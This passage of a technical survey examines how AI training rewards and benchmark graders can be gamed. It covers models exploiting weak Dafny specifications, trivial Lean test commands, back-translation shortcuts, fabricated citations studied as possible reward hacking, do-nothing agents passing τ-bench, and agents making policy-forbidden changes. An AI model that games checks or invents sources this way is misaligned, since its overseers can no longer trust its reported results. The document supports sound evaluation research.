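Dafny correctly accepted this program, because 0 is not negative, but the written specification was too weak to describe the task. It required about as little of the program as the assertion `result is not None` required of `average_price`. Unlike a test, a Dafny proof covers every permitted input, but that doesn't help if the specification requires almost nothing.

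To prevent cheating, Tan's reward function gave no credit to a program that altered the specification or used a command to bypass the verifier. The model could cheat without doing either. In another task, the postcondition compared the result with a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called that function.

Tan examined only the five tasks whose outputs the training software had logged, so the share of the 0.581 that came from such specifications is unknown. For later runs, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 tasks in a larger collection on how faithful each specification was, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was, and kept 1,149 of them. In a new run on these tasks, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. In a different setup, where the model could revise its program after reading the verifier's errors,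 the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The lower scores don't measure how much the model had exploited weak specifications before, because the filter also removed the easiest tasks.

### Adding a check of meaning

FormaRL's joint reward raised the share of ProofNet translations that passed both checks from 4.04% to 26.15%. Ordinary training of the same base model on 25,200 example translations reached 18.87%. But the joint-reward output that Huang and colleagues print for the holomorphic function problem is still wrong. One hypothesis includes the false claim that every set of complex numbers is open. Because anything follows from a false hypothesis, the theorem can be proved without using anything about the function. Another hypothesis should require the imaginary part to be constant, but it requires only that the imaginary part have the same value at two points whenever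 the function does, which is true of every function.

Huang and colleagues also reviewed samples by hand. They accepted 38.8% of FormaRL's compiling translations, while the judge used for evaluation accepted 50.4%. The judge was also too lenient with a translator that had not trained on this reward, accepting 37.4% where they accepted 25.0%. Because the two gaps were about as large, they found no evidence that training had taught the model to fool the judge.

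A lenient judge is more likely to accept at least one wrong translation when it sees several attempts at the same problem. On altered ProofNet statements, this judge rejected 79.68% of the wrong ones. If it sees eight wrong translations of one problem and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all eight is 0.7968⁸, or about 16%. Huang and colleagues therefore sent only the first compiling candidate to the judge.

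The ReForm system uses the same joint reward, and also rewards the model for accurately criticizing its own drafts. As scored by a judge model, it beat the strongest earlier systems by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with experts on 85.8% of 859 statements. Judging is harder when a statement depends on definitions elsewhere in a text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such statements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, found every defect in only 4.5% of the items that had two or more.

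A stricter alternative is to require a formal proof that the translation is equivalent to a reference. This needs a reference for every problem, and the search for a proof often fails. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 183 pairs of accepted translations, each pair from the same statement. The search proved equivalence for 113 pairs and left 70 undecided. If used as a reward, this check would probably reject many correct translations.

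A check of meaning can also guide a model while it works, without any training. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) built a harness that translates competition problems in four steps and then revises the result for up to five rounds. They compared revision using only compiler errors with revision using both compiler errors and a judge's comments on meaning. The table shows the share of first attempts on 300 problems that compiled and satisfied a separate judge.

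| Feedback | With a written solution | Problem only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.7% |
| Compiler errors | 75.0% | 42.7% |
| Compiler errors and comments on meaning | 77.3% | 50.3% |

Feedback from compiler errors alone helped a great deal here, even though compiling alone failed badly as a reward. This is probably because the model was revising a real attempt at the problem and was not being trained to prefer statements that compile easily. Comments on meaning added 2.3 points when the model had a solution to work from and 7.6 when it did not. With a solution, the judge inside the harness accepted 93.7% of the final translations and the separate judge accepted 77.3%, so the harness judge's verdicts overstate the success of the revisions.

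Most of these problems ask for an answer ("Find the smallest number...") without stating one to prove. A model that translates such a problem in one step tends to guess the answer and write it into the theorem. Even with both kinds of feedback, one-step translation did this in 70.9% of cases, compared with 2.7% for the four-step harness. A wrong guess compiles as easily as a right one but makes the theorem impossible to prove. The harness avoids guessing by stating that an answer exists, but Hirtz and colleagues acknowledge that a prover can sometimes establish this without finding the answer.

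### Translating the statement back

Another way to check meaning is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original problem. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, used this comparison as a reward for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second model, kept fixed during training, did the back-translation. Standard software converted both English texts into embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The reward was the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

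Training raised the average similarity from 0.513 to 0.669 on problems from the same collection as the training data, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on problems from the Putnam university competition. But when the supposed Lean statement looked like ordinary English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original problem word for word, which earned a perfect reward. FormaRL's model had learned much the same shortcut when it was rewarded only for consistency. Shebzukhov's reward also lacked a compile check, and he recommends adding one.

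That would remove translations that are really English, but the comparison would still be imprecise, because "greater than 40" and "greater than 400" probably get similar lists of numbers. Training and evaluation also used the same back-translator and similarity score, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the translations improved.

### Tests that must call the specification

Running examples can check part of a program specification's meaning. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have a model write each postcondition in two forms, one that states the requirement in logic and one that Lean can execute. They fix the test cases in advance. Some pair an input with a correct output, which the postcondition must accept, and others pair it with an incorrect output, which serves as a mutant and which the postcondition must reject. For example, the postcondition `result >= 0` would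 fail any test case with an incorrect output that wasn't negative.

The model also writes the test commands into its Lean file, so it could cheat with a command that passes whatever the specification is, such as `#guard 2 + 2 = 4`. A test therefore counts only if it calls a declaration from the model's output, such as the postcondition. A command that calls the postcondition and adds "or true" would still satisfy this rule, so the commands must also match the fixed test cases. A file with too few valid tests earns 0.1, one that compiles but fails its tests earns 0.2, and one that passes every stage, including several checks by judge models, normally earns 1.

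Reinforcement learning with this reward, applied to a 27-billion-parameter model already trained on examples, raised the share of specifications accepted on the first attempt from 18.7% to 65.7%. On Verina, a separate benchmark that compares the model's specifications with ones written by experts, the share rose from 57.3% to 91.9%. The second result is better evidence, because the reward did not use the experts' specifications.

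Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90 as correct. The other ten all had errors in the condition that defines a valid input. Wang and colleagues also proved that the two forms of the postcondition agree for 99.2% of accepted specifications. Such a proof can't reveal a misreading that both forms share, and an earlier expert review of the 300 problems in the team's own test set found nine such misreadings.

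## Research reports checked for the presence of citations

Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof, but no existing program can do the same for an argument in ordinary prose. A harness for research reports may check the citations instead. A *deep research agent* searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds, and writes a long report with links to its sources. The developer's program in the bus example only counted those links.

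### Five checks on a cited claim

Suppose the bus report says that electric buses lose 15% of their range at −10 °C. A harness could check whether the sentence has a citation, whether the link opens a page, and whether the page is on the topic, supports the claim, and is reliable. Each invented citation in the table fails one check later than the one above it.

| Citation after the sentence | First check it fails |
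|---|---|
| None | a citation is present |
| A link to a page that never existed | the link resolves |
| The home page of a search engine | the source is on the topic |
| A transport agency's page on buses in winter, which gives the loss as 32% | the source supports the claim |
| A manufacturer's advertisement, which gives 15% without any test results | the source is reliable |
| A trial of 40 buses over two winters, which measured 15% | none |

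The first three checks would give the same verdicts if the report gave 50% instead of 15%, so they are format-only checks of that number. A metric's name can suggest that it checks more than format. In *GANDR* (2026), a system that answers legal questions, "strict accuracy" tests whether citations resolve and have the right format, while a separate audit tests whether the sources support the claims.

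*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates financial research by agents, gives two real examples. One report said that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's case page, which the report cited, gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed.

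A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The verification prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) instructs a model to judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. It also instructs the model not to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

Some support checks deliberately ignore source reliability. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, instructs its citation verifier to disregard a source's authority. Yet *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found evidence of AI-generated content in about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment. Such sources may be accurate, but they may also repeat claims that nobody has checked.

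### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored three of these checks separately. They gave 130 research questions to agents built on 14 language models and required citations in a set format. A parser that doesn't use a language model split each report into sentences and paired them with their links. It also assigned a link at the end of a passage to the preceding sentences that had no link.

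The harness then fetched the cited pages. A link passed if its page opened. For relevance, a judge model read up to 5,000 characters of the page and checked whether the page and the sentence covered the same topic. For support, the judge compared the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page, and failed the citation if the page contradicted them, omitted them or left them uncertain. The table shows six of the models.

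| Model | Link works | Source is relevant | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The eleven commercial models averaged 98% for working links, 89% for relevance and 55% for support, so the link and relevance checks both overstate how often citations support the claims. They are also a poor way to choose a model, since GPT-5.4 had the best links and the second-best relevance but came ninth on support.

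The true gap may be smaller. A writer who puts a link at the end of a paragraph may intend it to support only the last sentence, but the parser tests the source against the earlier sentences too. The judge can also be wrong, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 of its judgements. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while link validity and relevance stayed above 92%. They attribute the decline in support to information overload. Another possible explanation is that agents that search more write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

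Part of the problem may be how agents find sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that embedding-based retrieval selects text on a similar topic. A search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect.

Claims can also lose their support when one agent passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, and most of the other agents had much higher error rates. In one system, AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported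 statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Telling the main agent not to use uncited information, and giving it source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

### Links to pages that never existed

A dead link may once have worked, or the model may have invented it. To tell these apart, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested each cited page and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a dead link *stale* if the archive had any copy of the page and *hallucinated* if it had none. They did not count pages that refused access, because publishers often block automated requests.

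Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links, but about two thirds of these were stale, which suggests it had found real pages through an outdated index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links, so all their dead links were apparently hallucinated.

The two deep research agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. Google's agent accounts for this difference, with a rate of 13.3% and an average of 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the search models.

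Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, but the archive doesn't have every page. A real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as hallucinated, which raises the rate.

They also released urlhealth, a correction tool that reports whether a link is live, dead with an archived copy, probably hallucinated, or unknown. In a test on 435 questions, three models could call the tool while writing and replace bad links.

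| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A second breakdown, which covers all the links the models proposed, is less favourable to GPT-5.1. In it, 0.6% of the model's links were dead and another 1.8% were probably hallucinated. For each model, the tool returned "unknown" for 10% to 20% of links, although most of the unknown links in a sample were live or blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

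The tool makes a report pass the second of the five checks. A model could pass that check by replacing an invented link with any live page, and the test did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

Support scores have the opposite gap, because they assume that the source exists. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Ten lead to invented pages, and 72 of the other 90 support their claims. A benchmark that skips pages it can't open reports 80% support, but only 72% of all the citations support their claims. Rao and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks overestimate reliability in this way.

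*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 were fabricated. References that matched a real article also contained errors. Across all 26 models, 97.1% of these references had the right journal, but only 51.7% had the right author list. When the list was wrong, the models typically named the correct first author and invented the others.

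### Whether invented citations are reward hacking

A model might invent a source because it doesn't know a real one, or because it learned to during training, if graders liked citations and didn't check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the second explanation and registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight models from three families answered them. Each family included a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, and versions from three stages of the *post-training* that turns it into an assistant. The study checked the citations against databases and with a judge model that could search the web.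 An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most on questions about obscure works | not confirmed |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | confirmed |
| A model's internal activations reveal which citations it invented | not tested on the planned 70-billion-parameter model; supported on an 8-billion one |
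| An evaluator that sees only surface features prefers post-trained answers | confirmed, mainly because they have more citations |

Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage. It rose about as much on questions about well-known works, and when Naboulsi added three more models, the rise on obscure works was slightly smaller. Naboulsi had expected the steepest rise on obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably hasn't learned it and would therefore be especially likely to invent one.

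Most of the increase was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The later stages therefore probably did not cause most of it, although the example answers could have come from models that already behaved this way.

The prompt had a much clearer effect. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74% and lowered it in base models from 9% to 1%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained rate only to 45%, so length explains little of the effect. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate doesn't show that they were more careful. A Qwen base model added later did cite often, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

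Part of the increase comes from counting an answer as fabricated if it contains any invented citation. If a model invents one citation in three, an answer with one citation has a 33% chance of counting as fabricated, and an answer with two has a 56% chance. Adjusting for the number of citations made the difference between base and post-trained models much smaller but did not eliminate it.

Instruction following could explain the rest. Post-trained models are trained to do what they are asked, and a request for two sources, like a required field in a schema, can leave them with no truthful way to comply. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because settling it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

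Naboulsi trained a simple evaluator on the number of citations and how plausible their format, authors and venues looked. It preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, and most of those pairs were ties. A careless reward like this one would therefore favour the number of citations more than convincing detail.

The fabrication rates are uncertain. In an early test on 50 citations, the checking procedure agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but labeling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the procedure detected 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi alone assigned all the human labels. The procedure also never identified a real work that failed to support the claim it was cited for, so the study measures whether sources exist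 but provides little evidence about whether they support the claims.

Rewards for research agents can check more than the number of citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) bases part of its citation score on the share of cited identifiers that match a passage in the citation store, so a report that cites only one identifier gets full marks on that part if the identifier is valid. The rest of the score comes from a judge model, which rates whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all. A claim that needs a citation but has none earns nothing from the judge.

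### What a check of support costs

A program can test whether a link works with a single request, but checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for academic papers. A model first rewrites the claim to isolate what the cited paper should support. It then reads the whole paper and picks out up to ten relevant sentences, and a classifier decides whether the citation is accurate or has a minor or major error.

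This costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, including 1 cent for reading the paper. Checking a report with 113 links would cost about $1.40. If a training run produced 10,000 reports with 40 citations each, checking them all would cost about $4,900. Searching for relevant passages first reduces the amount of text the model has to read. *Peerify* (2026), which verifies claims in peer reviews, reports about 2,200 tokens per claim with this method and 21,000 with the full document.

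Automatic checks of claims against evidence still make many errors. The best fully automatic versions that He and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of 0.69, averaged over the three verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Even when people had prepared the claims and selected the evidence, the best model reached only 0.75.

Having people check citations costs far more than checking them automatically. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that the organisers could afford to have people judge only the first.

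### Where judges of support disagree with people

Thakur and colleagues compared those human judgements with GPT-4o's on a scale of full, partial and no support. The two agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, labelling 1,211 pairs as having no support, while people gave that label to 2,338. For another set of pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label before judging, and agreement was 72%, perhaps partly because the label influenced them.

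When another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements from the first set, they agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. The original human judges sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the sentence it was checking. The human and GPT-4o scores still ranked the systems similarly (τ above 0.79), so a judge like this is safer for comparing systems than for accepting a particular citation.

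A later study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), also found a judge model lenient. Fifteen researchers checked 80 claims, and the model agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not, which in a harness would be a false pass. Agreement was higher in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, where a judge model and an expert reached a Cohen's κ of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). That figure also covers whether the source exists, which is probably easier to judge than whether it supports the claim.

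A stricter judge can wrongly reject citations that do support their claims. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran several verifiers on the same outputs and found that the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to 14–18% with a strict one. Much of the difference came from false rejections, since the strict verifiers accepted only a quarter of the claims marked as supported in human-checked data. The verifiers also flagged different citations. One verifier accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another called unsupported, so a developer who sends only flagged citations to a human reviewer would send a largely different set depending on the verifier.

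## Customer-service tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

Unlike a research agent, a customer-service agent leaves behind a database that a program can compare exactly with the correct one. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the software company Sierra, grades agents mainly this way. The agent works for an airline or an online shop and talks to a customer simulated by another language model. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools to read or change the company's records.

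### How τ-bench grades

Each task comes with *reference actions*, the tool calls that would handle the request correctly. When the conversation ends, the grader takes four steps:

1. It computes a hash of the database the agent left. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical data.
2. It resets the database and carries out the reference actions.
3. It computes the hash of the result and compares it with the first one.
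4. It searches the agent's replies for any strings the task requires, such as a price.

The agent passes if the database hashes match and the strings are present. If a customer asks to cancel one of two bookings, an agent that cancels the wrong one or both fails, because the comparison covers the whole database and so detects changes nobody requested.

Mistakes in tool calls that change data matter most under this grader. *SABER* (2025) analysed τ-bench runs by three models and found that each additional deviation in the number of such calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks.

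Some tasks deliberately ask for something the policy forbids. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and the task requires no particular string in the reply, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

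| What the agent does | Is it right? | Database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains why it can't give a refund | yes | unchanged | pass |
| Ends the conversation without a word | no | unchanged | pass |
| Promises a refund but doesn't issue one | no | unchanged | pass |
| Cancels the flight and issues a refund | no | changed | fail |

An unchanged database is necessary but not sufficient for a correct refusal. The verdict on this task doesn't depend on anything the agent tells the customer.

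### Agents that return nothing or everything

Zhu and colleagues tested two trivial agents on the benchmark.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at once without doing anything | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing. The agent that output the whole database also left it unchanged, so it passed the same tasks as the do-nothing agent and a few more. The extra tasks also require an unchanged database, but the reply must contain a string from the data. If the required string is "4", a dump of the whole database will almost certainly contain it.

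Repeating the test doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. τ-bench measures reliability by pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of *k* attempts. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as *k* grows because the agent sometimes fails a task it has passed before. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% and it looks perfectly reliable.

These tasks can also hide how well an agent does on the others. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 (38%) can be passed by doing nothing. Suppose an agent passes all 19 and 10 of the other 31. It scores 58% overall but passes only 32% of the tasks that require more than leaving the database alone.

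Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong too, since real agents often fail refusal tasks by giving the customer what the policy forbids. Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the benchmark's successor, and they made a forbidden change in 58 of 300 airline episodes and 2 of 240 retail episodes. The refusal tasks therefore test whether an agent gives in to the customer, but not whether it refuses for the right reason.

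### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues separate two requirements for a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent succeeded.

When an agent passes by doing nothing, the benchmark violates either task validity or outcome validity, depending on what counts as success. If success means leaving the database unchanged, the task is invalid, because an agent can succeed without knowing anything about fares. If success means refusing correctly, the task may be valid, but the grader has passed an agent that failed it. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, yet in their scorecard they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct the points under outcome validity.

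Their *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* turns these requirements into specific questions. Several of its items would have exposed the two trivial agents.

| Checklist item | Agent it exposes |
|---|---|
| The required text is too complex to guess | both |
| An agent can't pass by listing every possible answer | the one that outputs everything |
| The target state is too complex to reach by trivial changes | the one that does nothing |
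| The developers report how trivial agents score | both |

The last item is a known-answer control for a whole benchmark, and it takes only a few lines of code. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had reported a trivial baseline, using a search engine.

The item about the target state is harder to satisfy because a correct refusal always leaves the database unchanged, so a grader needs other evidence. For tasks where the agent should take no action, *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) requires both an unchanged state and an answer that cites exactly the records that support it. An agent therefore fails if it says nothing or lists every record.

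Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause if a condition is true and infers the stored data from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. This check overstated performance by 32.5%.

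### What later versions changed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools. To pass these tasks in Inspect Evals, a British government collection of evaluations, an agent must make all the required tool calls correctly and reach the right final state, so a silent agent would fail any telecom task that requires a call. For the airline and retail tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still describes success as passing a database check and conveying the required information.

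In March 2026 Sierra released another version, with banking tasks and spoken conversations. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, says the release also corrects wrong reference actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the grading criteria of older tasks. EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 task fixes. Sierra's announcement doesn't mention agents that do nothing or give a new score for one.

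Some of the original answer keys had the opposite fault and counted correct refusals as failures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents hosted at Princeton, offers a cleaned set of 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to its *Benchmark* page, some of the excluded tasks had keys that required cancelling flights against the policy. An agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

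### Testing the grader as a program

The two trivial agents pass because of how the tasks and the grading rule were designed. A grader can also have bugs in its code. Chen tested τ-bench's grader for such bugs in an audit published in October 2026. The audit uses five *invariants* (properties that must hold for every task) and three known-answer controls.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Invariant 1 | Calling the grader doesn't change the state it grades |
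| Invariant 2 | Two calls give the same verdict and leave the same state |
| Invariant 3 | The order in which episodes are scored doesn't affect the verdict |
| Invariant 4 | If the grader hits an error, it restores the state and reports the error |
| Invariant 5 | After the session ends, the database is still as the agent left it, with no later actions in the record |
| Do-nothing control | An episode fails if the agent does nothing, or says the right words without making the required changes |
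| Reference control | The reference solution passes |
| Spelling control | An accepted alternative spelling of a required string passes |

Chen used mutation testing to find out what these checks detect, making 21 faulty versions of the grader that covered seven kinds of defect. For each kind, the right-hand column gives the check that was the only one to catch at least one of the faults.

| Defect in the grader | Indispensable check |
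|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | do-nothing control |
| Restores the database only if no error occurs | invariant 4 |
| Doesn't restore the list of recorded actions | none, since several checks detect it |
| Lets the order of scoring affect the verdict | invariant 3 |
| Always passes | do-nothing control |
| Ignores the database | do-nothing control |
| Accepts only one exact spelling | spelling control |

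Chen ran the faulty versions on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain, which gave 63 cases. In 57 of them, Chen showed that the faulty grader behaved differently from the correct one, and the checks detected 54 of those. The checks raised no false alarm on a repaired grader. Chen wrote all the faulty versions, so this result doesn't predict how many unknown bugs the checks would find.

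A grader that always passes satisfies every invariant, because it never accesses the database and gives the same verdict every time, regardless of order. It also satisfies the reference and spelling controls, because the correct verdict for both is a pass. It gets only the do-nothing control wrong, because the correct verdict there is a fail.

The three missed cases were the same faulty grader in each of the three domains. It was one of the graders that always pass, and it hid its own errors. Invariant 4 tests what happens when a grader hits an error. Because this grader never reported one, the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. An audit should therefore count "not applicable" results separately from passes.

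The do-nothing control would not necessarily have caught Zhu and colleagues' silent agent. The repaired grader passed this control on the airline tasks, although the repair only restored the database and did not change how refusals are graded. The control must therefore have used tasks that require a change to the database. A silent episode passes a refusal task by design, so the control catches the agent there only if the person running it decides that the pass is wrong.

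### A correct verdict and a wrong second reading

The audit found a bug in τ-bench's grader, which didn't restore the agent's database after carrying out the reference actions. The verdict was still correct because the grader had hashed the agent's database before carrying out those actions. The benchmark's own runner uses that verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the bug doesn't affect its scores.

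Chen's own harness scored each episode a second time after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference actions, so the harness compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that only said goodbye could therefore pass the database check on a task that required a change. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to the benchmark and the second scoring to the harness.

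The provider couldn't reproduce the model outputs, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database instead of running the agents again. The replay matched all 33,402 recorded tool results, which is good evidence that it was accurate. Across 4,320 episodes on 30 retail tasks, database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The error also distorted the comparison between agents. The correction lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, with 98.0%, to third, with about 64%. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max moved ahead of it, but their scores were too close to tell which of the two was better.

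Scoring a finished episode twice, as invariant 2 requires, would have revealed the bug without a model or a human reviewer. The full audit is harder to apply to other benchmarks. Chen tried it on one and couldn't complete it, because an outside program had no way to reconstruct the correct final state.

### Ungraded episodes stored as failures

The opposite error occurs when the grader never runs and the harness records a zero. Liu (2026) found this error in HAL's airline results, as reported in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. τ-bench runs its grader only if the agent calls a tool that ends the episode, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer answers with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent usually sent a closing message and exited, so often neither condition was met and the grader didn't run.

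HAL had graded only 51% of the general-purpose agent's episodes, compared with 98% for an agent written for the benchmark. Liu graded the ungraded episodes by replaying the agent's actions. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general-purpose agent's score rose from 30% to 43%. Across nine models that HAL had run with both agents, a gap of 13 percentage points between the agents disappeared.

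Most of this gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent can pass these tasks without doing anything useful, which is the weakness Zhu and colleagues found. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, where the score rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly passing episodes on these tasks, the agent made the required change itself.

The records of these episodes are also unreliable. When the grader carries out the reference actions, τ-bench adds them to the same list as the agent's actions, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution. A model trained on one of these records would be learning from an episode in which the agent did nothing.

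Grading old episodes with newer software can introduce further errors. τ²-bench's regrading command mis-scored four files of telecom results because it rebuilt the episodes without the customer's tools. The customer's actions therefore had no effect, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The command printed warnings but still returned a score.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors in their records and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks, but did not change the archived numbers. Liu recommends publishing each score with the share of episodes that reached the grader. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would know to interpret the score with caution.

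A benchmark can grade an unfinished episode instead of automatically failing it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excludes the roughly 27% of runs that failed because of infrastructure. When an agent runs out of time, Terminal-Bench still grades the state it left, and 11.8% of these timed-out runs passed.

### When evaluators disagree about the same episode

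A company without a reference database may ask a language model to judge the conversation. Im's November 2026 study compared such judges with the benchmark's grader on 2,160 airline and retail episodes from τ²-bench. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the grader in only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 episodes that the grader failed, the judge passed 929.

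To find out which was right, Im and another person at the same organisation labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They found 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should have refused, and 55 that were correct in every respect.

Im also tried a much simpler check, which compares whether the task calls for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The table shows how this check and the others did on the labelled episodes.

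| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check for a change | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's grader | 0 | 9 |

The smaller judge repeated its verdicts reliably but still passed nearly all the forbidden changes, so consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected most of the correct episodes.

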